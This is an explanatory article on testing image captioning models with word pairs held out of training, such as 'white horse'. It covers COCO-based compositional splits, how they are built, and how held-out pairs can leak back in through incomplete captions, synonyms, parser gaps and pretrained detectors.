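# Testing models on word pairs held out of training, and why phrase-level evaluation can miss composition

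## What does a test on unseen word combinations measure?

A test on unseen word combinations checks whether a model that has learned two words separately can use them together. For example, a model might learn to describe photographs from training data that contain white dogs and brown horses but no white horses. After training, researchers show it photographs of white horses and read its descriptions. If it writes "a white horse", it cannot have copied the phrase from a training example. If it writes "a brown horse", it has probably repeated a combination from its training data.

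"White" and "horse" are *primitives*, single words or concepts that can combine with others. A *word pair* is a noun with an adjective or verb that applies to it, such as "white horse" or "bird flies", and the adjective or verb is the pair's *attribute word*. A caption about a white dog next to a horse contains both words but not the pair "white horse". A pair is *seen* if it occurred in training and *novel* if it did not. Researchers often make a pair novel by deleting every training example of it while keeping both of its words in other pairs, and such a pair is called a *held-out pair*. The *generalisation gap* is the score on seen pairs minus the score on novel pairs.

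*Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning* (Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a purple dog, which anyone who understands "purple" and "dog" can describe the first time they see one. A model has a similar ability, called *compositional generalisation*, if it can correctly describe a scene using a new combination of concepts that appeared in its training. The paper holds 24 pairs out of training, including "white horse".

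A test on unseen word pairs measures systematicity, one of several abilities called composition. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) defines systematicity as the ability to recombine known parts and rules, so that a model that has learned "red" and "car" can handle "red car". The survey distinguishes this from productivity, the ability to handle expressions longer than any in training, and from substitutivity, the ability to give the same answer when a synonym replaces a word. A model could therefore handle every held-out pair and still fail on long sentences.

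### Where the idea comes from

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* made systematicity a challenge to neural networks. It observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but real speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two sentences, and the thoughts they express, consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They also assumed the principle of compositionality, which says that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to each expression in which it occurs. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". The neural networks of the time, which they called connectionist, learned statistical associations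 and had no such parts built in. Their design therefore didn't rule out a "punctate" mind, able to think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, though such a network might still implement a mind.

A fair test on unseen word combinations uses only words that appeared in training, because not knowing a word is different from being unable to combine words. A person can know the word "cat" and have a good grasp of English without knowing what a deciduous conifer is. Similarly, if "horse" were missing from training, failure on "white horse" would only show that the model had never learned the noun.

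A score on held-out pairs cannot settle the 1988 dispute, however, because it records only behaviour, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a toy language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table that lists all four behaves perfectly but does not explain why there are four sentences and not three, whereas an analysis into two terms and a relation predicts exactly those four. Goodale and Mascarenhas use "generalisation" to mean success in new cases, while systematicity in the older sense also requires an account of why the success is no accident. A model that passes on "white horse" has therefore generalised, but how it did so remains an open question. A real failure is more informative, because a model that demonstrably knows both words and cannot combine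 them has just the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said human minds lack.

What a high score shows also depends on whether the combinations are new, which is hard to guarantee. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a large family of small artificial languages, in which made-up words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". They argued that the network matched human systematicity. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-examined the 200 languages of the validation set, ignoring which word named which colour or operation. In 179 of them, the combination of operations also occurred in the 100,000 training languages. High scores could therefore come from remembered patterns combined with an ability to work out what the new words stood for. Even so, the network was unreliable, answering only 41% of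 the queries correctly on its worst language.

### COCO and Flickr30k

Most work on word pairs in images uses two collections of photographs, each with five captions per picture. The larger is COCO (Common Objects in Context), described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015). The collectors searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of 80 object categories and for types of scene. Crowd workers then wrote the captions, under instructions to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. The training part has 82,783 photographs and the validation part 40,504, for a total of 123,287 photographs and a little over 600,000 captions.

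Workers decided for themselves which details were unimportant, and they generally used verbs and adjectives less consistently than nouns. Chen and colleagues found that people nearly always write "elephant" when a photograph contains one, but use an adjective like "bright" inconsistently. This causes two problems for a test on word pairs. A caption that mentions only "a horse" is weak evidence that the horse was not white, and a model that leaves out the colour is doing what many of the human writers did.

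Flickr30k is about a quarter of the size. Young, Lai and colleagues collected 158,915 captions for 31,783 photographs, mostly of people in everyday activities (*From image descriptions to visual denotations*). Plummer, Wang and colleagues later linked the phrases in those captions to 275,775 boxes drawn on the images, so a researcher can look up which region "an orange hat" refers to (*Flickr30k Entities*, 2015). They counted 44,518 distinct object names, with about six objects per name. With so few objects per name, a given word pair will often have few examples to hold out.

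### What a random split lets through

Models are usually tested on a *random split*, which assigns each example, such as a captioned photograph, to either training or test. The test photographs are new to the model, but they may show the same things as the training photographs. If a collection has thousands of pictures of men on surfboards, some will end up in each set, and the model can describe a test picture with a sentence it saw in training. COCO's training, validation and test sets are also divided by photograph, and nothing prevents the same combination from appearing in more than one of them.

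An image captioning system can score about as well as a neural network on a standard measure without composing anything. *Language Models for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that only copies. For each test photograby, it finds the 90 most similar training photographs, pools their captions, and outputs the one that overlaps most with the others, so every word pair it produces appeared in training. The system scored 26.0 on BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a caption shares with human reference captions. A recurrent neural network that generated captions scored 25.7, but 60.3% of its captions were already in the training set, compared with 4.8% of captions written by people.

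A companion paper, *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015), tested the copying method on COCO's public test server, where it ranked second or third among eight automatic systems on most of the measures. With five reference captions per image, it scored 27.9 on BLEU, while captions by humans scored 21.7. But human judges rated only 27.6% of one copying system's captions as at least as good as a person's, compared with 34.0% for a system that assembled captions from words it had detected in the image, although the two had almost the same BLEU score.

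A model can therefore score high on a random split either by memorising word combinations or by composing them. The first of the two 2015 papers offers a hint of how to tell which. Devlin and colleagues sorted the test photographs by their resemblance to the training photographs. The copier beat the word-detecting system by 33.2 to 29.9 on the most familiar fifth, but lost by 18.4 to 20.9 on the least familiar fifth. Visual resemblance is a crude measure of novelty, though, because a photograph can have unusual lighting or an unusual camera angle and still show a brown horse in a field.

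### What a compositional split shows

A *compositional split* controls the novelty directly by dividing the data so that the test combinations never occur in training but their primitives do. An early example on COCO is *Learning to generalize to new compositions in image understanding*, by Atzmon, Berant and colleagues (2016). They reduced each caption to a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (man, ride, horse), which avoids the problem of grading whole sentences. A parser and some hand-written patterns produced 444,000 image-triplet pairs. After limiting the vocabulary to 300 nouns and 50 relations, and keeping only images in which an object detector found both the subject and the object, they had 21,213 pairs left, on 14,577 photographs.

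The list of unique triplets, not the photographs, was then divided into five parts. Each part served once as the test set while the model trained on the other four, and no image or triplet appeared in both the training and test sets. If a noun would have appeared only in the test set, its triplets were moved to the training set.

They compared two models. One was Show, Attend and Tell, a leading recurrent captioning network of the day, which they retrained to output triplets. The other was a structured model that gives each candidate triplet a score

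$$f(s,r,o) = w_S f_S(s) + w_R f_R(r) + w_O f_O(o) + w_{SR} f_{SR}(s,r) + w_{RO} f_{RO}(r,o)$$

in which *s*, *r* and *o* are the subject, relation and object, each *f* is a partial score, and each *w* is a weight that the model learns. There are terms for single words and for neighbouring words, and none for all three at once, so Atzmon and colleagues could say that this model is unable to memorise a triplet. The measure was precision at 1, the share of cases in which the top-ranked triplet matches one from the human captions.

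| Model | COCO's own split | Compositional split |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent captioner | 9.4% | 0.85% |
| Structured model | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Structured model, relation scored by frequency alone | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Chance draw from training frequencies | 0.028% | 0.014% |

The two main models look about equally good on the ordinary split, but on the compositional split the recurrent network loses nine tenths of its precision and the structured model loses a little over four tenths. The recurrent network had reached 15% on its own training triplets, so it had learned something, but little that was useful for new combinations. Making the network smaller, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not solve the problem.

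The compositional test images were probably not much harder in themselves. In the third row of the table, a simplified structured model did slightly better on the compositional split than on the ordinary one. This model scored relations by how common they were in training and ignored the image at that step. If the images were much harder, its score should have dropped too.

The absolute numbers are low partly because the scoring counts a correct triplet in different words as an error. When Atzmon and colleagues checked 100 of the structured model's predictions by hand, 32 described something that was in the image and 23 were reasonable descriptions of it. They acknowledge that synonyms also make the split less strict, since (man, ride, horse) can be in training while (person, ride, horse) is in the test. A new triplet may also be made of familiar word pairs. The model can have trained on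 men riding things and on people riding horses, and the structured model has a term for each pair, (man, ride) and (ride, horse). Holding out a word pair is a more severe test because the only smaller parts the model can have seen are single words.

Both models are long out of use, so 0.85% is not a measure of current systems. The comparison still matters because the two models nearly tied on one split of the data but differed by a factor of seven on another.

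### Filling in hidden words

Testing with triplets removes the need to write a full sentence. When a model does write a full caption, it can leave out the word pair being tested. Devlin and colleagues point out in the companion paper that "a red car" is a better caption than "a car" if the car is red, and a much worse one if the car is blue. A model that is unsure of the colour therefore does well to leave it out, and the tester then learns nothing about whether it could have combined the two words.

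*Masked prediction* rules out that workaround. The tester hides some words of a human-written caption, and the model has to fill them in from the image and the remaining text. *Visually Grounded Continual Learning of Compositional Phrases* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses this task on COCO and Flickr30k, and also gives the model unlabeled boxes around the objects. *MetaReVision* (Xu, Kordjamshidi and Chai, 2023) uses the same format. In its illustration, training contains a red bus and an old chair, and the test shows a red chair with both words of "red chair" hidden. Both groups start the language-and-image network from random weights, so that it cannot have learned the held-out pairs from earlier training on other text.

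In this format, the visible words give away part of the answer. After "a man rides a", "horse" is a fair guess even without seeing the photograph. The choice of which words to hide also matters a great deal. In Jin and colleagues' data, the hidden span always contains a noun but doesn't have to include an adjective or verb. Xu and colleagues object that most of the spans are phrases like "the car", which contain nothing to combine.

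## How is a split that holds out whole word pairs built?

The held-out pairs in both masked-prediction datasets come from the split that Nikolaus and colleagues built on COCO in 2019 to test captioning models. They chose a vocabulary, grouped synonyms, and used a parser to find which adjective or verb belongs to which noun in each caption. They then discarded pairs with too few photographs, removed the remaining pairs from the training data, and made test sets from photographs that show the removed pairs.

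### Choosing the words

A model that cannot distinguish white from brown will fail on "white horse" whether or not it can combine words. Nikolaus and colleagues therefore looked for words describing things that an image-recognition network was likely to recognise. For nouns, they started from COCO's 80 object categories, which such networks identify reliably, and divided "person" into "man", "woman" and "child". The most common adjectives in the captions describe colour, size, age, texture or quantity, and the researchers kept those for colour and size. For verbs, they chose simple actions such as "eat", "ride" and "fly".

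The evidence that networks encode an object's size is weaker than the evidence that they encode its colour. Earlier work had shown that networks classify the colours of objects accurately. For size, Nikolaus and colleagues assumed that a network that can draw a box around an object also encodes how big the object is. But when they compared boxes in COCO, those around birds described as big in captions covered 14,708 pixels on average, and those around birds described as small covered 15,063. Of the six nouns they tested, only "table" showed a significant difference, and the *small* tables had the larger boxes.

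One reason is that an object's size in a photograph depends on its distance from the camera. Another is that a big bird is only big for a bird, whereas "white" means much the same for a horse and a truck. In the slides of a talk on the split (*Compositional Generalisation in Image Captioning*), Elliott (2020) calls all of the adjectives intersective, meaning that a white horse is anything that is both white and a horse. That definition fits colours better than sizes. A model that fails on "big bird" may never have learned what "big" means, which is a different problem from being unable to combine it with "bird".

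Nikolaus and colleagues next grouped synonyms, treating each primitive as a set of words, because a split that removes only the exact words "small dog" leaves "little dog" in training. They took the noun synonyms from an existing table for COCO's categories and wrote the other lists by hand. "Eat" includes "chew", "bite" and "graze", for example, while "white" and "fly" have no synonyms. The size lists are very broad. "Big" covers 13 other words, including "tall" and "wide", and "small" covers "narrow", "short" and "thin", so a long, narrow table counts as a small table. Broad lists keep more near-copies of the pair out of training, but they also make it less clear which concept the model has to combine with the noun.

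### From captions to 24 pairs

Nikolaus and colleagues ran a dependency parser over the captions to find out which words belong together. The parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "a brown horse by a white fence", it links "brown" to "horse" and "white" to "fence". Both links have the label "adjectival modifier", which Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) define in *The Role of Syntactic Planning in Compositional Image Captioning* as any adjective that modifies the meaning of a noun. The software also reduces words to their base form, so "flying" and "flies" both count as "fly".

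Nikolaus and colleagues then kept only pairs with more than 100 photographs in COCO's validation set. The rarest pair they used, "big cat", has 103, so each photograph accounts for about one percentage point of that pair's score. The most common, "child holds", has 664. Pairs of a verb and an inanimate noun were too rare to include.

The same 24 pairs work much less well on Flickr30k, a smaller collection. Xu and colleagues found no test photographs there for eight of them, including "bird flies" and "blue bus". Three pairs, "child holds", "brown dog" and "child stands", account for 90 of the 141 test photographs counted across all the pairs. Xu and colleagues consider their COCO data more reliable for novel pairs.

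The 24 pairs use 12 nouns, seven adjectives and six verbs. Nikolaus and colleagues held the pairs out in four groups, shown in the columns below.

| Type of pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, animate noun | black cat | brown dog | white horse | black bird |
| Colour, inanimate noun | red bus | white truck | blue bus | white boat |
| Size, animate noun | big bird | small cat | big cat | small dog |
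| Size, inanimate noun | small plane | big plane | small table | big truck |
| Transitive verb | man eats | woman rides | child holds | horse eats |
| Intransitive verb | woman lies | bird flies | bird stands | child stands |

A transitive verb takes an object, as in "a man eats a sandwich", and an intransitive verb does not. "Horse eats" may not belong in its row, because caption writers often describe a horse as grazing, and "graze" usually has no object. Nikolaus and colleagues left the pair out of an analysis of transitive verbs for this reason.

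### The sets in symbols

Let $x^n$ be the *n*th photograph in a collection of *N* photographs, and let $s^n_1, \dots, s^n_K$ be its *K* captions. In COCO, *K* is 5. The whole collection is

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\langle x^n, s^n_1, \dots, s^n_K\rangle : n = 1, \dots, N\}$$

Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the two concepts in the pair, such as "white" and "horse". With slightly different letters, the definition of the training set in Nikolaus and colleagues' paper is

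$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}} = \{\langle x^n, s^n_1, \dots, s^n_K\rangle : \nexists k \; (c_1 \in s^n_k \wedge c_2 \in s^n_k)\}$$

In words, a photograph stays in training if none of its captions contains both concepts. The validation and evaluation sets follow the opposite rule:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{val/eval}} = \{\langle x^n, s^n_1, \dots, s^n_K\rangle : \exists k \; (c_1 \in s^n_k \wedge c_2 \in s^n_k)\}$$

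The validation set, which is used to decide when to stop training, comes from COCO's training photographs, and the evaluation set comes from COCO's validation photographs. The two sets contain only photographs with at least one caption that includes both concepts in a held-out pair, so the validation set includes the pairs that the training set lacks.

Nikolaus and colleagues call the missing combination a *paradigmatic gap*, a term they credit to participants in a workshop on compositionality. In linguistics, a paradigm is a set of words that can fill the same place in a phrase, such as "white", "brown" and "black" before "horse". In a grid with nouns down the side and attribute words along the top, each cell is a word pair. Holding out "white horse" empties one cell, but the horse row still has "brown horse" and the white column still has "white dog".

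The split removes a COCO photograph and all five of its captions from training if any one of the captions contains one of the 24 held-out pairs. On average, only 1.57 of the five captions for such a photograph contain a held-out pair, so deleting just those captions would leave photographs of white horses in training with captions like "a horse in a field". A photograph of a white horse still stays in training if none of its captions mentions the colour.

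A single caption is also enough to put a photograph in the test set. Some test photographs are therefore weak examples of the pair, such as a multicoloured vehicle that only one person out of five described as blue. Requiring two or three captions to mention the pair would make the test set cleaner but smaller, and pairs like "big cat" already have few photographs.

### Which captions contain "white horse"?

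The formulas only test whether both concepts occur in the same caption, whereas the parser checks whether one word describes the other. To see the difference, suppose a researcher wants to hold out "white horse" from a toy collection of six photographs, each with one caption.

| Caption | Rule based on co-occurrence | Rule based on grammatical links |
|---|---|---|
| a white horse in a field | remove | remove |
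| a brown horse by a white fence | remove | keep |
| the horse in the yard is white | remove | remove, if the rule covers "is white" |
| a white pony at a gate | remove, if "pony" counts as "horse" | remove, if "pony" counts as "horse" |
| a white dog on a sofa | keep | keep |
| a brown horse pulling a cart | keep | keep |

If "pony" counts as "horse" and the grammatical rule covers "is white", the co-occurrence rule leaves two captions in training and the grammatical rule leaves three. The extra caption is the one about the brown horse by the white fence, which contains both words but doesn't describe a white horse. Both "white" and "horse" remain in training under either rule.

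A model that learns only that "white" and "horse" tend to appear in the same captions might write "white horse" without having worked out what is white. The co-occurrence rule prevents this by removing every caption that contains both words, and it doesn't depend on a parser, which can make mistakes.

But removing the caption removes a useful example of *binding*, which means attaching each attribute to the right object when a scene contains several. Removing all such captions also makes the training text unnatural, because no caption that mentions a horse mentions anything white. A captioning model could learn from this to avoid "white" after writing "horse", and might then fail the test because of how the split was built.

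The grammatical rule keeps these captions, but it needs a precise definition of a link. In "the horse in the yard is white", "white" is the predicate and not an adjectival modifier, so a rule that looks only for adjectival modifiers would leave this caption in training. Similarly, parsers usually attach the verb to the noun in "a bird flying over water", but the noun to the verb in "a bird flies over water". A rule that follows links in one direction would catch only one of these captions.

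The choice is easier for the test set, where each photograph should have a caption in which "white" describes the horse. Taken literally, the co-occurrence formula would put the brown horse by the white fence in the test for "white horse", and a model that correctly described the horse as brown would get no credit. A cautious builder could use the broad rule to remove training data and the narrow rule to choose test photographs, which would leave photographs that meet only the broad rule out of both sets.

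It is less clear which rule produced the actual COCO split. The paper's formulas describe co-occurrence, but Nikolaus and colleagues used grammatical links to find candidate pairs and to score generated captions, counting a caption only if the adjective or verb depends on the noun. The README of their *compositional-image-captioning* repository has instructions for training and testing on the four ready-made splits but no description of how captions were matched.

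The paper's counts suggest that the split used grammatical links. For the split, the paper counts 395 photographs for "small table" in COCO's training and validation sets combined. Its comparison of box sizes has 1,860 for the same pair, even though that analysis leaves out photographs whose captions disagree about the size. For "big truck", the counts are 608 and 1,945. Most likely, the analysis of box sizes counted captions like "a small cup on a table", while the split did not.

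Xu and colleagues recounted the training captions that contain each pair, using their own grammatical rules, and their results mostly fit this explanation. For 23 of the 24 pairs, they found more captions than photographs, as expected if every photograph has at least one caption with the pair. The exception is "white boat", with 261 captions for 373 photographs, so at least 112 of those photographs have no caption that counts as mentioning a white boat under their rules. Two research groups can therefore hold out the same 24 pairs and still disagree about which photographs contain them.

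### What makes a split valid

The basic conditions for a compositional split apply to text as well as photographs. In *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, Fu and Frank (2024) state them for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their test items combine two kinds of inference. The first depends on a verb. For example, "he manages to catch his dog" implies that he catches it, but "he tries to catch his dog" does not. The second is an ordinary inference, such as from catching a dog to catching a pet.

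One test item asks whether "a man tries to catch his dog" implies "a man catches his pet". The training data contain "tries to" with a different action, a girl attempting a stunt, and the step from dog to pet with a different verb, in a sentence about a man who fails to catch his dog. The model has therefore seen both parts, but never together. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of verb inferences, $\mathcal{N}$ the set of ordinary inferences and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of their combinations. Fu and Frank require that

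$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{C}_{\text{test}} = \varnothing, \qquad \mathcal{V}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{V}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal{N}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{N}_{\text{train}}$$

For word pairs, $\mathcal{V}$ becomes the set of attribute words, $\mathcal{N}$ the set of nouns and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of pairs. The first condition then excludes the test pairs from training, and the other two ensure that the attribute words and nouns in those pairs still appear in training.

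These conditions are a minimum, because a word can occur in training without the model learning it. A single photograph of a horse would satisfy the condition on nouns. The size adjectives in the COCO split occur thousands of times, which satisfies the condition on attribute words, but the box measurements suggest that a model can learn little about the meaning of "big" from the photographs.

Measuring the generalisation gap validly also requires a fair set of seen pairs. If a model does worse on the held-out pair "white horse" than on the seen pair "man surfs", that may be because horses are harder to recognise than men. "Brown horse" and "white dog" are better comparisons for "white horse" because together they contain both of its words. Jin and colleagues compared their held-out pairs with the part of their regular test set that uses the same individual words.

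In *Combine to Describe*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and Eshghi (2022) used a looser comparison. They tested a captioning model on the first group of six pairs and on an equal number of random photographs in which the two words of a pair do not occur together. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive words, the model scored 116.0 on the random photographs and 105.9 on those with held-out pairs. They attribute the difference to the model's inability to combine the words. But the two sets of photographs can differ in many other ways, and the BLEU scores were almost the same, at 35.9 and 36.1.

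Another way to get a fair comparison is to keep the test photographs the same and change the training data. Nikolaus and colleagues trained a second copy of one of their captioning models on all of COCO's training photographs, including those showing the held-out pairs, and tested it on the same photographs as the first. Only the second copy was trained on pairs such as "white horse", so differences between photographs cannot explain the gap between their scores. The method requires an extra training run, and the second copy gets slightly more data.

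### Four training sets or one

The cleanest way to test 24 pairs would be to train 24 models, each missing one pair. To save time, Nikolaus and colleagues trained four models, each missing one of the groups of pairs in the table above. No group could remove more than 5% of the training data, and no two pairs in a group could share a word. Each group removes between 2,845 and 3,176 of the 82,783 training photographs, or less than 4%. The final score is the average over all 24 pairs, so the 103 test photographs of big cats together count as much as the 664 of children holding things.

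The rule against shared words keeps each gap in the grid small. When a model is tested on "black bird", its training data still contain big birds, flying birds and standing birds, and "black" occurs with "cat". The model can still learn almost everything it normally would about birds and the colour black, so a failure is more likely to come from not combining the two.

Jin and colleagues instead removed all 24 pairs at once from their training, validation and regular test data, which left a single training set. The README of INK-USC's *VisCOLL*, the repository that contains their code, has instructions to copy the split files and occurrence files from the 2019 repository, so the matches between captions and pairs are the same in both. Xu and colleagues also describe removing all photographs related to the 24 pairs. Using a single training set takes much less computation, especially for Jin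 and colleagues, who compared several training methods on two kinds of network.

Simultaneous removal takes away up to 11,913 of COCO's training photographs, or about 14%, compared with less than 4% for each of the four groups. The loss is also concentrated on a few words:

| Word | Held-out partners | Most partners missing from one training set, grouped removal | Partners missing, simultaneous removal |
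|---|---|---|---|
| bird | big, black, flies, stands | 1 | 4 |
| cat | big, black, small | 1 | 3 |
| plane | big, small | 1 | 2 |
| big | bird, cat, plane, truck | 1 | 4 |
| small | cat, dog, plane, table | 1 | 4 |
| white | boat, horse, truck | 1 | 3 |

Simultaneous removal probably makes the test harder for most pairs. A model tested on "black bird" under grouped removal can learn from up to 992 photographs of big, flying or standing birds that simultaneous removal would take away. The remaining photographs are also less varied, because their captions mostly mention birds doing something other than flying or standing. A low score on "black bird" could then mean that the model learned "bird" poorly, rather than that it cannot combine the word with "black".

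For some pairs, though, simultaneous removal could make the test easier. Under grouped removal, a model tested on "small plane" has trained on up to 967 photographs of planes described as big in their captions. It may have learned to describe every plane as big, even when "small plane" is correct. Simultaneous removal of both pairs prevents the model from learning this bias, but also leaves it with no examples of planes described by size. Whether the test becomes easier or harder overall may depend on the model.

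Jin and colleagues compare held-out pairs with seen pairs that share the same words, which corrects for part of the problem. If a model has learned "bird" poorly because so many photographs are missing, its scores on "white bird" and "black bird" should both fall, and the gap between them changes less than either score. The correction is incomplete because, when four of a word's pairs are held out, the model may still handle the word in familiar pairs but have learned it too poorly to combine it with anything new.

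Neither research group trained the same model under both schemes, so their results cannot show how large the effect is. Scores from the two schemes are not directly comparable, even though papers describe both as using the same 24 pairs. Bugliarello and Elliott kept the four groups, so in this respect their scores are directly comparable with those of Nikolaus and colleagues. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used only the first group, so their average covers six pairs, and an unusual result on one pair, such as "red bus", can shift it considerably.

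## How can a held-out pair still reach the model?

Searching the captions for white horses and removing the matches still leaves some photographs of white horses in the training data. Some of their captions don't mention the colour, and others express the pair in words or grammar that the search missed. A part of the model trained earlier on other data may also have learned the pair from that data.

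### Photographs with incomplete captions

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes what is in an image from what people think is worth saying about it. Even for the photographs that the split removes, an average of only 1.57 captions mention the pair, so some photographs left in training will show a pair that no caption mentions.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose each of the five writers mentions the pair with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that nobody mentions it is $(1-p)^5$, and the average number of mentions among photographs with at least one is

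$$\frac{5p}{1-(1-p)^5}$$

Setting this to 1.57 gives a $p$ of about 0.23 and a 27% chance that nobody mentions the pair. That chance varies a lot between pairs. Xu and colleagues count 500 captions for the 264 training photographs of white horses, which implies that about 14% of all such photographs, or about 40 in addition to the 264, stay in training. For "big cat", with 216 captions for 184 photographs, the same formula gives about two thirds, although people may disagree about whether a cat is big.

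These figures are probably too low. Writers are more likely to mention the colour of a horse that fills the picture than of one in the distance, and photographs of distant horses are the most likely to have no mention at all.

This split therefore removes "white horse" from all the training captions but removes only some of the photographs of white horses. The remaining photographs make it easier for a captioning model to recognise a white horse as a horse, but their captions all omit the colour, so they also train the model to write just "a horse".

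To remove white horses from COCO's training set, a researcher can list every training photograph with a box drawn around a horse, ask people what colour the horse is, and remove the photographs that show a white one. Misra and colleagues' method, which trains image classifiers to allow for what people leave out, could narrow down the photographs to check. For a new collection, it may be easier to ask caption writers to include colours. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that instructions affect which kinds of information annotators include.

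### Synonyms that are not on the list

Nikolaus and colleagues took their noun synonyms from *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image captioning. For each COCO category, Lu and colleagues retrieved the 200 closest words in a set of word vectors, which place words with similar uses near each other. They then checked the words by hand, which left 413 for the 80 categories. "Pony", "mare" and "foal" all count as "horse", so the split treats "a white pony" as a white horse. The list also includes misspellings such as "refridgerator".

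The adjective lists are much shorter. "Brown" includes "brownish" and "dark-brown", but "white" and "black" have no synonyms, so "a pale horse" or "an off-white horse" stays in training. The noun list also has gaps. It includes dozens of birds, such as "goose" and "osprey", but not "hawk", so a caption about hawks flying doesn't count as an example of "bird flies".

Some single words express a whole pair. The word lists count "kitten" only as "cat" and "puppy" only as "dog", so photographs of kittens stay in training when "small cat" is the held-out pair. A model can learn from them what a small cat looks like. If it then writes "a kitten" for a test photograph, it gets no credit, because the scoring uses the same lists and requires a separate word for "small". "Crow" and "blackbird" cause the same problem for "black bird".

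A list can also be too broad. Lu and colleagues' list has "surfboard" under both "boat" and "surfboard", so "a white surfboard" may count as a white boat. Xu and colleagues used almost the same list, but their program may have put surfboards only under "surfboard", which could explain why they counted so few captions with a white boat.

The simplest remedy is to retrieve the words nearest to each adjective and verb and check them by hand, as Lu and colleagues did for nouns. The check should also cover single words that mean the same as the whole pair.

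### Captions that the parser misses

A rule based on grammatical links fails when the parser makes a mistake or the rule doesn't cover a construction. Besides "the horse is white", a common case is two adjectives joined by "and". In "a white and black cat", parsers usually attach "white" to "cat" and "black" to "white". A rule that requires a direct link to the noun would extract "white cat" but not "black cat", so the caption would stay in training even when "black cat" is held out. Xu and colleagues' rules do cover this construction, since they extract "black dog" from a caption about a white and black dog.

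Their paper also contains signs of a larger leak. Their model, MetaReVision, retrieves similar examples from a database of training captions and photographs, and chooses its answer from the words in them. For a test caption about birds flying, the retrieved examples include flying geese and flying hawks. Another is labelled "black bird", which is a held-out pair. For one caption about a blue bus, three of the four retrieved captions mention a red bus, and "red bus" is also a held-out pair.

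The missing synonym explains the hawks, but a parser is unlikely to miss "a red bus". Either the database still contained photographs that the split should have removed, or the printed examples came from a larger collection than the one used in the experiments. The first problem would affect the test directly, because if the model has to fill in "red bus" and retrieves a caption about a red bus, the answer is among the words it can choose from.

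The co-occurrence rule catches all of these constructions, though it still depends on the synonym lists. A researcher who wants to keep captions like the one about the brown horse by the white fence can apply both this rule and the grammatical one, then read only the captions flagged by just one of them.

### Parts trained on other data

Most image captioning models receive image features, which are lists of numbers computed by an already trained network, so what they learn about images doesn't come from the captions alone. One of the two captioning models that Nikolaus and colleagues tested, Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention, gets its features from an object detector that was explicitly trained on attributes.

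In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) trained this detector on Visual Genome, which contains 108,000 images in which annotators labelled objects and their attributes. The detector learned 1,600 object classes and 400 attribute classes. To predict an attribute, it combined the features of an image region with a code for the correct object class. For a region showing a white horse, it received "horse" and was trained to predict "white", which adjusted the features to make that prediction easier. The captioning model receives only the features, not the predicted labels, but those features come from a network trained on the held-out combination.

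The detector had probably also trained on many of the test photographs. About 51,000 Visual Genome images are also in COCO. Anderson and colleagues made sure that no image was in the training set of one collection and the test set of the other. But they used a different division of COCO, which set aside only 10,000 photographs for validation and testing. Nikolaus and colleagues took their test photographs from COCO's full validation set of 40,504, so the precaution did not cover at least 30,504 of those. If the overlap is spread evenly over COCO, the detector trained on about 12,600 of these uncovered photographs.

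Stanford's download page for GQA, a set of questions about images, warns about this kind of overlap. It says that features trained on Visual Genome may give "false" scores on GQA's validation set because the detector has already trained on those images. *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (Jiang, 2020) identifies Visual Genome's object and attribute labels as one of two main reasons these features work so well for answering questions.

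The detector's features seem to improve colour descriptions only slightly, at least on ordinary test data. Anderson and colleagues compared their captioning model with a version that used features from a plain image classifier. The detector's features raised the score for colour from 12.2 to 12.7 and for size from 3.9 to 4.5 on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions. The benefit could be larger for held-out pairs, since the captioning model has no other source for them.

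Pretrained language components can leak a pair without any images. Word vectors learned from large amounts of text reflect which words occur together, and a language model such as BERT will have read "white horse" many times. Nikolaus and colleagues decided against both because the resulting model might not have the intended gaps. The three studies of the 24 pairs compare as follows:

| Model | Image features | Language components |
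|---|---|---|
| Nikolaus and colleagues, Show, Attend and Tell | Image classifier | No pretraining |
| Nikolaus and colleagues, Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention | Detector trained on Visual Genome objects and attributes | No pretraining |
| Jin and colleagues | Detector trained on Visual Genome objects only | No pretraining |
| Xu and colleagues | Not stated | No pretraining |

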